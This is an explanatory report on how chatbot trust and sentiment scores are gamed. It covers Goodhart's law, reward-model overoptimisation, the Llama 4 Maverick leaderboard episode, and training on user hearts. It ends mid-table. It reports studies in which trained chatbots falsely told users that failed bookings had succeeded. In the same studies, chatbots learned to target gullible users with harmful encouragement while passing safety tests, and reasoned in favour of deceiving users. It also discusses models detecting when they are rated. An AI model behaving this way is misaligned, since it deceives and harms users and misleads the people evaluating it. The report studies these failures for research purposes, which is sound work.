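# How Trust, Coherence and Sentiment Scores for AI Systems Are Gamed

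## What these scores stand for and why optimising them breaks them

Developers and researchers use trust, coherence and sentiment scores to judge how well an AI system deals with people. Most of these systems are chatbots built on language models, which are programs that generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing. A developer may use a score to choose between two versions of a chatbot, to compare a chatbot with a competitor's, or to train one, which means adjusting it so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

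Each of these scores has a target, which is what people want to know, for example whether a chatbot deserves trust. Nobody can measure the target directly, so the score uses a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for it, such as the tone of a reply, the approval of users, or how often the system gives the same answer twice. Gaming a score means raising it without improving the target.

### Relational and affective alignment

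Alignment is how far an AI system does what it ought to do. Relational alignment is how well the system's conduct serves one particular person over time. Affective alignment covers the emotional side of that conduct, meaning whether the system's tone and responses fit the person's state and interests.

*LCAM* (Reani and Tian, 2026) defines alignment in conversation as a calibrated fit among the system's behaviour, the user's goals, the demands of the task and the norms of the setting. It divides this fit into five layers. The perceptual layer covers whether the user can notice what matters, so a warning at the end of a very long answer fails there. The semantic layer covers whether user and system mean the same thing, and the affective layer covers emotional stance. The cognitive layer covers whether users can reason with the output and keep their own judgement, and the ethical layer covers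 whether they understand the system's authority and limits. Any layer can fail through underfit (too little) or overreach (too much). In the affective layer, coldness is underfit, while overreach includes simulated intimacy and sycophancy (agreeing with, validating or flattering someone more than the facts or their interests warrant).

If alignment is a fit, there is a right amount of warmth for a given person in a given situation, and more than that is worse. A score that always rises with warmth is therefore flawed even before anyone optimises it. Reani and Tian give the example of a published counselling dialogue in which a simulated client suspects that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot mirrors and validates the thought, and the client's belief about herself becomes more negative. Licensed psychologists judged the reply over-validating, though it would probably have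 scored highly on a measure of supportive tone. Reani and Tian's framework is conceptual, and they apply it to only one dialogue. They have not yet tested whether different people would code the same conversation the same way.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that long contact with a system changes a person's preferences and perceptions, so the system partly shapes the approval it receives. They use the term "social reward hacking" for cases where a system's social and emotional cues secure short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. A score for a single reply also cannot measure effects that appear only over an extended period, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes as a possibility.

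### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is something a user feels or does, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) likewise treats trust as a characteristic of the user and trustworthiness as a characteristic of the system. The two don't always match, because people can trust a bad adviser or distrust a good one.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) distinguishes between warranted and unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user who relies on an accurate chatbot because it sounds soothing has unwarranted trust, even if the advice is good, since the same tone would have led them to trust bad advice too.

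Researchers often aim for trust calibration, a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that studies tend to measure this by counting how often users follow the system's recommendations, which presupposes that somebody knows which recommendations were correct. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly names the shorter path, but the hiker who takes it finds no shelter, slips and suffers a head injury. Distance was only part of what the hiker needed to consider. Benk and Sokol also warn that a system may change its user's beliefs and goals, and so change the benchmark for judging it. A trust score built on users' ratings has a simpler problem, because users may misperceive how trustworthy the system is, as *From Trust to Appropriate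 Reliance* (2026) notes.

### Three proxies, and four meanings of "coherence"

A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text is. A hotel manager might score guest reviews with a program that counts "lovely" against "dirty". The same program can grade a chatbot's replies, but it will rate kindly worded bad advice above blunt good advice.

A credibility weight is the share of influence that one judge or source has in a combined verdict. People weight opinions informally when they choose a restaurant and listen most to the friend whose past tips worked out. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) does this formally for AI systems, using PageRank and TrustRank, two web search algorithms that rate a page by the links it receives from other pages. The weak point is the source of the weights, because a group of friends who praise one another's taste can all come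 to look like experts.

A consistency score measures how closely a system's answers agree with one another. A police officer checks consistency by asking a witness to tell the story twice, and both honest witnesses and liars who have rehearsed tend to pass.

People use "coherence" to mean at least four different things. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she cannot travel before noon, gives it a timetable with trains at 13:10 and 14:40, and asks which train to take.

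- The reply may read smoothly from one sentence to the next. That is fluency, and it is compatible with any error at all.
- If the reply recommends a train at 9:15, it contradicts the user's words.
- If it recommends a train at 13:30, it contradicts a source, the timetable.
- If it recommends 13:10 today and 14:40 when she repeats the question tomorrow, it contradicts the system's own answers.

A reply can have one of these properties without the others. A chatbot that always recommends the 13:30 is consistent with itself even though that train does not exist. A chatbot that never contradicts the user will go along with a user who has misremembered the station. A coherence score measures freedom from contradiction, so it means little unless one knows what the replies were checked against. Even a reply free of all three kinds of contradiction can fail to answer the question, which is the problem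 the semantic layer in LCAM concerns. In Reani and Tian's example, a user asks about financial "risk", meaning long-term losses, but the system takes the word to mean short-term price swings.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart said of British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern later gave the remark its popular form, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it.

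*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a score can break it. An imagined trust score can illustrate all four. A company asks users after each conversation to rate, from 0 to 10, how far they trust its assistant, and averages the ratings. The score is meant to measure whether the assistant deserves that trust, meaning that its advice is sound and it admits what it does not know.

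The company tests fifty versions and ships the one with the highest score. Part of the winner's lead comes from better advice, and part comes from luck, because that version happened to get easygoing users. Selecting on the score selects for both, so next month's ratings will probably be lower. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

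Extremal Goodhart appears when the company selects harder for high ratings. Among ordinary replies, longer explanations may go with sounder advice and higher ratings. If the company keeps selecting for ratings, it may end up with three-thousand-word replies that impress users who can no longer check them. The relation found among ordinary replies need not hold at that length. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge can tolerate.

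In causal Goodhart, the company changes something that accompanies good advice but doesn't cause it. Versions of the assistant that check their sources give better advice and also cite more, and users trust citations. So the company instructs the assistant to add citations. Ratings go up, but the assistant checks its sources no more than before. The correlation between citations and good advice was real in the old data, but it no longer holds.

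Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. A team that earns a bonus for its assistant's high trust scores may show the rating form only after conversations that ended cheerfully. Manheim and Garrabrant link such cases to the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The other party could also be the assistant, if it can detect when it is about to be rated.

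### The score as target plus error

Regressional Goodhart has an exact form. Write M for the score and G for the target, and let

M = G + error.

Suppose that target and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution (bell curve), with a mean of zero. An assistant scores 4. Its target value might be 4 with no error, 0 with an error of 4, or anything in between. Large values are so unlikely under a bell curve that the most likely split is an even one. If the variance, or spread, is 1, a split of 2 + 2 is about 55 times as likely as 4 + 0. The expected target value is 2, half the score.

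Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With zero means it reads

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

If the error has three times the variance of the target, a score of 4 implies an expected target value of only 1. The score overstates the target, but a higher score always goes with a higher expected target. A company in this position should therefore keep optimising but discount the scores it gets.

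Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which predict approval and whose output helps to train or select another model's replies. To have a target they could measure, they used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised replies against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they drew n candidate replies and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest, a method called best-of-n, the large model's score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected replies have moved from the system's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), other researchers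 found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no reward model.

### When the highest scores are the least informative

Much depends on how often the error takes extreme values. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare, but far more common than on a bell curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two people together own ten billion dollars, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it. By contrast, two people whose heights add up to four metres are both tall, because height is not heavy-tailed.

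Scores behave like the wealth example when the error is heavy-tailed and the target is not. On a bell curve with variance 1, a value of 20 is e¹⁵⁰ times rarer than a value of 10. Under a power law whose density falls with the fourth power of size, it is only 16 times rarer. If the target follows the bell curve and the error follows the power law, a score of 20 almost certainly combines an ordinary target value with a very large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected target value approaches the overall average as the score rises, so picking the top scorer becomes no better than picking at random.

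A high score can be worse than uninformative. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the target is bounded and the error follows a power law, score and target can correlate negatively among the top candidates. A poor candidate needs a large error to pass a high threshold, and power-law errors exceed the size needed by an amount that is, on average, proportional to that size. A candidate with target value g that passes a high threshold m has an expected score of m + (m − g)/(β − 2), where β is the exponent of the power law, so the worse candidates that pass score higher on average. The paper derives a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If score and target have a correlation of 0.99, one should keep at least the top 14 per cent of candidates. Safely picking the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

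They also simulated a content recommender whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen, and scored it with a measure that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the score and the target had a correlation of 0.8, but the highest-scoring version had a target value of only 986, while the highest target value available was 56,539. They call the simulation a toy, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the same feedback from system to user in real relationships.

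Evidence from actual reward models is milder. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n selection on 65 combinations of task and reward model, using tasks with checkable answers. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate controlled test, a reward model given mathematics answers without the questions made its best picks from 4 candidates and was about six percentage points less accurate with 256. The audit the paper proposes needs known outcomes to compare the scores with, so it would be much harder to run on trust and warmth, which have no answer key to check against.

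### When the error depends on the target

Apart from the simulation and the tests on real models, all of this assumed that error and target are independent. That is a strong assumption for a relational score. A chatbot that gives sound advice has less need of charm, and flattery may well vary most when the advice is worst.

Such dependence can do damage without any heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores both follow bell curves, with the correct ones higher on average and the wrong ones more spread out. In a large enough sample the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one, at roughly

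n = exp( (gap in means)² / (2 × (gap in spreads)²) ).

With a gap of 1 in the means and 0.5 in the standard deviations, that is about 7 candidates. Halving the gap in standard deviations raises the number to about 3,000. Gui and colleagues similarly conclude that when errors are largest for the worst answers, even normally distributed errors can make the selected answer worse than one picked at random.

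*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies outcomes by what happens to the target as the score increases without limit.

| Outcome | What happens to the target | A combination that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Goes to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed target, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Goes to its maximum, although its correlation with the score fades to zero | Normal target, normal error |
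| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed target, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Goes to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the target is lowest |

Their contribution is to drop the independence assumption. When target and error are jointly normal and the target has the larger variance, correlation between them changes the numbers, but the outcome is still benign. This is consistent with the problem Gui and colleagues found for normal errors, which arises when the spread of the error grows as the target gets worse. In the jointly normal case, that spread is the same at every level of the target.

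With heavy tails, the outcome can be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which low target values go with large errors, and the expected target falls to its minimum instead of returning to average as the score threshold rises. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the fall faster. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected target to a quarter with a tail exponent of 3, and to an eighth with an exponent of 4. This is one constructed case, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a thin-looking tail doesn't guarantee safety when the error depends on the target.

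### Three routes to a gamed score

The equations contain no term for motive. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from the earlier literature that the gap between score and quality widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. In practice, a score can drift from its target in three ways.

One is selection or tuning by a developer, who tries several versions or sets of instructions and keeps whichever scores best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system in which a change to the instructions raised the rate at which an automated judge approved the system's reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new version had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects was unchanged. A developer can do this knowingly, but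 keeping the highest-scoring version is enough to cause it without any intent.

Training can also optimise a score. The model is adjusted to raise the score, so whatever raises it becomes more common. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model through training on legal questions. Its answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew by an average of 86 words, while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Nothing in the training process had to recognise the flaw in the reward for this to happen. Kirk and colleagues suggest that social reward hacking may be most worrying in this form, when neither system nor user intends it, because people find it harder to spot than a deliberate threat.

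In the remaining route, the model itself recognises that a measure is in use and acts to raise it. Only this route requires intent. Gao and colleagues classed it as adversarial Goodhart and set it aside because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to attempt it, but they warned that their curves might break down once models could. Current models are far more capable, so that judgement is no longer very reassuring. It is impossible to tell from a higher score alone which route produced it. If the model recognises the measure, it should behave differently when it expects a rating than in otherwise identical conversations where it does not, and an adversarial test can check for this.

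## Positive tone and human votes: Llama 4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta tuned a version of its language model Llama 4 Maverick to please voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. That version ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked 32nd. The same month, the site's operator published an estimate of how much a cheerful tone helps a model win votes.

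### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question and receives replies from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better reply, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched the site in 2023, and it later became a company named LMArena, now called Arena. By October 2025 it had collected more than 4.2 million votes, according to the economist El Hadi Caoui's *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025).

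The operator converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model has one rating, R, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that voters prefer one model to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points to 91 per cent. The operator's software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, and it gives a vote for a charming answer the same weight as a vote for a correct one.

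### Two versions of Maverick

When Meta launched Maverick, it advertised a rating of 1417, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta disclosed in the small print that this rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" it had "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Developers could not download that version.

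LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In these, the experimental version wrote longer and more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then entered the released version, which came 32nd with a rating of about 1273, 144 points below the experimental version. That gap implies that voters would have preferred the experimental version to the released one in about 70 per cent of comparisons (1/(1 + 10^(−0.36))).

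LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference, and promised to update its policies. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge noted that Meta had not broken any explicit rule. Within a month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning (excerpted in Willison, 2025). He saw this as a reason to distrust the leaderboard and rely instead on what users of Meta's own products say and do. Such user feedback and behaviour also measure approval, and using them becomes riskier when a company trains on them.

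Researchers from Cohere Labs and several universities counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the Llama 4 release, according to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). Some of these researchers had entered their own models and felt that the site had treated them unfairly. Picking the best of 27 produces some regressional Goodhart, since the top scorer is probably lucky as well as popular. If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the top rating would be about 20 points too high. That would explain only a seventh of the gap between the two Mavericks, so most of the gap probably came from the tuning.

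The operator replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of variants, release the top scorer and keep the other scores private. The operator's policy had also failed in Maverick's case, because the published score belonged to a model Meta never released.

Whether this was gaming depends on what the leaderboard is meant to measure. The team behind it has said that it reflects "our community's preferences by design", according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. By that standard, 1417 was a fair rating of the experimental version, and the fault lay in using it to advertise a different model. But most people who consult a leaderboard want to know which model gives better answers, and there is little evidence on that for the experimental version because outsiders could not run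 their own tests on it. A journalist who read the published comparisons for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters preferred replies that were "often incorrect and overly verbose", but this is one reader's impression, without a count of errors. Epoch AI's page *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models the research institute was tracking at the time of release, based on an index of capability tests. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks are only roughly comparable, but the released Maverick placed higher on the tests than in the voting.

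### Correcting for length and formatting

The site's operators had known for some time that voters respond to presentation. In 2024 they introduced a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains (LMSYS was the research group behind the site). It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here β is a model's strength, and one unit of β equals about 174 rating points. Each z measures how the two replies differ in one feature of style, and each γ measures how strongly votes follow that feature. For length, z starts as

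(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and LMSYS then normalises it, so that features with different units become comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) get a value of −0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens get −0.33. The other features are the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The software estimates all the βs and γs together from the votes, and β then stands for how well a model would do against an opponent whose replies had the same length and formatting.

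Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Correcting for these features moved OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which gives shorter answers, rose from 16th to 10th.

Style control had a much smaller effect on the experimental Maverick, which fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder. That leaves most of the gap to 32nd place unexplained. Voters may have liked the content of its replies, or something about their manner that style control did not adjust for.

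### Adding tone and emojis

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and called the result sentiment control. They had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and assign the chatbot's replies to one of five classes, from very negative ("angry, sarcastic") through neutral ("calm, factual") to very positive ("extremely enthusiastic"). They instructed it to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's style and emotional expression. They also counted emojis, and added the tone classes and emoji count to the regression alongside length and formatting.

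They also published the raw win rates, before any correction. Each row gives the percentage of comparisons that a reply in that tone won.

| | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
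| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. A neutral tone lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative replies, however, beat negative ones 65 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this comes from requests such as "roast me", where users prefer a chatbot that plays along to one that holds back.

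After the regression controlled for tone and emojis, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. But the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.0285 for very positive and −0.0258 for neutral, compared with 0.2381 for length. The coefficient for emojis was only −0.0039, so Maverick's emojis probably won it few votes on their own.

If each feature was normalised by dividing it by its standard deviation, as is usual, these numbers imply that an advantage of one standard deviation in length adds about 41 rating points. That raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50 to 56 per cent. The same advantage in very positive tone adds about 5 points, which raises the chance to 50.7 per cent. Moving from neutral to very positive covers more than one standard deviation, so the full effect of tone is larger, but it would still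 fall well short of the raw 64 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of almost 100 points.

Most of the raw advantage must therefore come from things that accompany a positive tone, including length and formatting. When Chen and colleagues dropped both from the regression, the coefficient for very positive tone rose to 0.0419, so length and formatting account for about a third of that larger figure. Caoui found that newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta tend to be more upbeat than older ones. Newer models are also usually better, so a cheerful reply had a good chance of coming from a stronger model. Tone seems to have helped Maverick, but these results make it unlikely that tone alone put it in second place.

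### What the correction can miss

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that positive tone may go with better answers. The regression gives every model its own β, which accounts for the model's average quality but not for differences among its replies. A reply that solves the user's problem may sound upbeat for that reason, while one that reports failure sounds glum. The coefficient for positive tone then includes some real quality, and the correction gives too little credit to models that succeed. LMSYS raised the same concern about length, since a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. For tone, such a trial could show voters a minimal pair, with the same reply in a warm and a flat wording.

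The tone labels are also a proxy. LMArena published a sample reply for each class. In the very negative sample, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened, that nobody can transport a country, and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt but correct, and hardly angry or sarcastic. In the neutral sample, by contrast, the chatbot fails a simple word puzzle, and in the negative one it concludes that a girl with one sister has seven sisters. A few samples don't establish an error rate, but they show that the classifier can mislabel plain disagreement as hostility. Random labeling errors would also shrink the estimated effect of tone, leaving some of the advantage in the ratings after the correction.

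A developer can also gain votes through features that the regression leaves out. Caoui analysed 241,768 comparisons from 2024 and 2025 and found that voters strongly dislike tentative replies, such as "this might help" or "I don't know". Neither style control nor sentiment control, as published, has a term for hedging. A company could therefore train its model not to hedge, and neither control would adjust for the votes it gained, even though a trustworthy adviser has to admit ignorance. Assertive replies became more common between the two periods in Caoui's data, but this doesn't prove that developers were chasing votes, since more capable models may have more reason to be confident.

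### Is friendliness part of the target?

One can reasonably argue against correcting for tone at all. Users talk to chatbots about illness, exams and quarrels, and many want a friendly reply. If friendliness is part of what makes a reply good, removing its effect makes the rating less accurate. Arena itself wrote in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", and that it worried more about stylish replies that hide errors.

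Caoui goes further and treats tone as a product feature that users value. Voters in that study also preferred positive replies to neutral ones, and the share of positive replies rose from 12 to 18 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Caoui estimates that the value users got from chatbots grew by 38 to 54 per cent between July 2024 and July 2025. For the average user, more intelligent models account for 61 per cent of the gain, and better-liked tone, readability and formatting account for most of the rest. For practical advice, tone, readability and formatting account for 44 to 47 per cent of the gain.

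I find no reason to doubt that people enjoy a friendly reply.

 

However, these votes measure enjoyment at one moment. Conversations in Caoui's data averaged 1.31 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange, and such a vote contains almost no information about relational alignment. Voters also strongly disliked negative replies. Caoui's example is "this is a terrible idea", which is sometimes the advice a person needs.

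### Style and sentiment on the leaderboard in 2026

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company switched its new search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. This implies that style control had become the default for the text leaderboard. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in votes from a new source. Voters favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

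Chen and colleagues announced in April 2025 that sentiment control would soon come to every category, but it does not appear in the changelog, which runs from July 2025 to October 2026. The changelog does include a change relevant to the Maverick affair. Since September 2025, a model that companies first tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag after its release, until enough new votes have come in.

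Arena's main addition has been a direct check for errors, a factuality ranking that has been available since July 2026 but is off by default. Arena samples comparisons, extracts the claims that can be verified on the web, and has search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The model with the higher average wins the comparison on factuality, and Arena gives these results a weight of 25 per cent alongside the human votes. After checking more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people like a model and how factual it is. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 is one of two models whose scores drop sharply as the weight on factuality increases, although it was much more factual than its predecessor.

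This check doesn't require deciding how much style is too much, but it covers only part of what a relational score is meant to measure. In about a quarter of text comparisons, neither reply contained a checkable claim, and in those cases Arena uses the votes alone. A reply to someone who is grieving or furious with a friend may contain no checkable claim, so its tone can sway the vote without any check on its advice.

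Arena now also ranks models without asking anyone to vote. Its AutoEvals feature, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to 30 July 2026, uses reward models based on millions of past votes. If voters favoured long and cheerful replies, the reward models probably score such replies higher too, and they can grade far more replies than human visitors can.

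## Hearts and thumbs-up as training rewards at Meta and OpenAI

Chatbot companies can collect more approval ratings than any leaderboard, because their own users can tap a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down under a reply. These ratings cost nothing to collect, and a company can use them as a reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test what such training might teach a model.

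### An experiment with simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they labeled the best-rated ones thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

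The conversations had four settings in which a user might approve of a chatbot's bad behavior. In the therapy setting, users described an urge to do something harmful and liked a chatbot that encouraged them. In the political setting, they liked a chatbot that agreed with them. In the booking setting, users wanted a ticket and disliked hearing about errors, but the booking tool failed and they could not see that it had. In the advice setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they tried it.

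Within a few rounds, the chatbot behaved worse in every setting. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk users out of the trip. The adviser left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad conduct, which is implausible for therapy, where many people value hard truths. So Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users rewarded good advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges. The background descriptions of this minority hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage those urges, while it behaved well with everyone else. It could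 still tell the two groups apart when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

This result should be expected, because the reward is highest for a chatbot that treats the two groups differently. Giving everyone good advice loses points with the 2 per cent, and encouraging everyone loses points with the other 98. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade it, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in their messages.

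Scores on standard public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, even for the most harmful models. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users showed no difference at all, presumably because the test questions did not contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also mixed conventional safety data into the training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the public test scores.

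They then used an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) to remove harmful conversations from the data before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the judge was worse at recognising. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the overt cases, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it missed.

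When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often expressed willingness to deceive users for their own supposed good. The reward can explain this seemingly strategic behaviour without any intent, and a model's written reasoning does not reliably reflect how it reached its answer.

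The experiment used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that their result would still apply if only a small share of real users rewarded bad conduct. That seems plausible, but the simulation cannot show how large that share is or how much a company's other safeguards would limit the effect. Evidence on real users came from Meta the following year.

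### Why Meta chose the heart

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI assistant on its users' reactions. Developers usually train on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but the Meta team argued that these annotators may not share everyday users' priorities.

Meta's researchers wanted a reaction that was common enough to supply training data, clearly positive, and linked to lasting satisfaction. Users could press and hold one of the assistant's replies to leave a heart. They left one on only about 0.1 per cent of messages, but the assistant sent so many that there were still enough hearts to train on.

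The team measured lasting satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after the first day. They controlled for the number of messages each person sent on the first day and how often that person generated images. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8 per cent higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. The team chose the heart because it had the strongest link to retention of the three.

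This is weak support for using hearts as a reward. People who already like the assistant probably leave more hearts and also come back more often, in which case extra hearts would not bring anyone back. The regression also describes a rise of ten percentage points, which is a hundred times the average heart rate. Meta's largest later gain took the rate from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent. Even if hearts did cause retention at the rate in the regression, that gain would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02 per cent. Han and colleagues reported hearts from their live test and left retention and trust as signals to explore in future.

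### Predicting hearts

A model in training produces far more replies than users could react to, so the team built a reward model, P[Love], that estimates the probability that a reply receives a heart. They trained it on 1 million examples from real conversations. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's reply and a label for whether the user left a heart. The team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 per cent, because a model has little to learn from when only one example in a thousand is positive.

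On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] scored 0.85 on a standard measure of discrimination, meaning that it gives a reply with a heart a higher score than one without 85 per cent of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length, at 0.10, which is reassuring after what happened with Chatbot Arena.

The team also read through the data and found that hearts tended to go to encouraging replies, pleasant ends to conversations, and factual answers that users believed to be correct. P[Love] was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team left this problem to a separate safety reward.

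Before training anything on P[Love], Han and colleagues checked it against ten versions of the assistant that Meta had already tried on users, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. They used P[Love] to score each version on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured in live use. The correlation was 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. They concluded that Meta could use P[Love] to stop the release of any version that would earn fewer hearts, as long as it also ran separate checks for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

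### Three weights and their results

The team then trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B. All three had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive one. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions.

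| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
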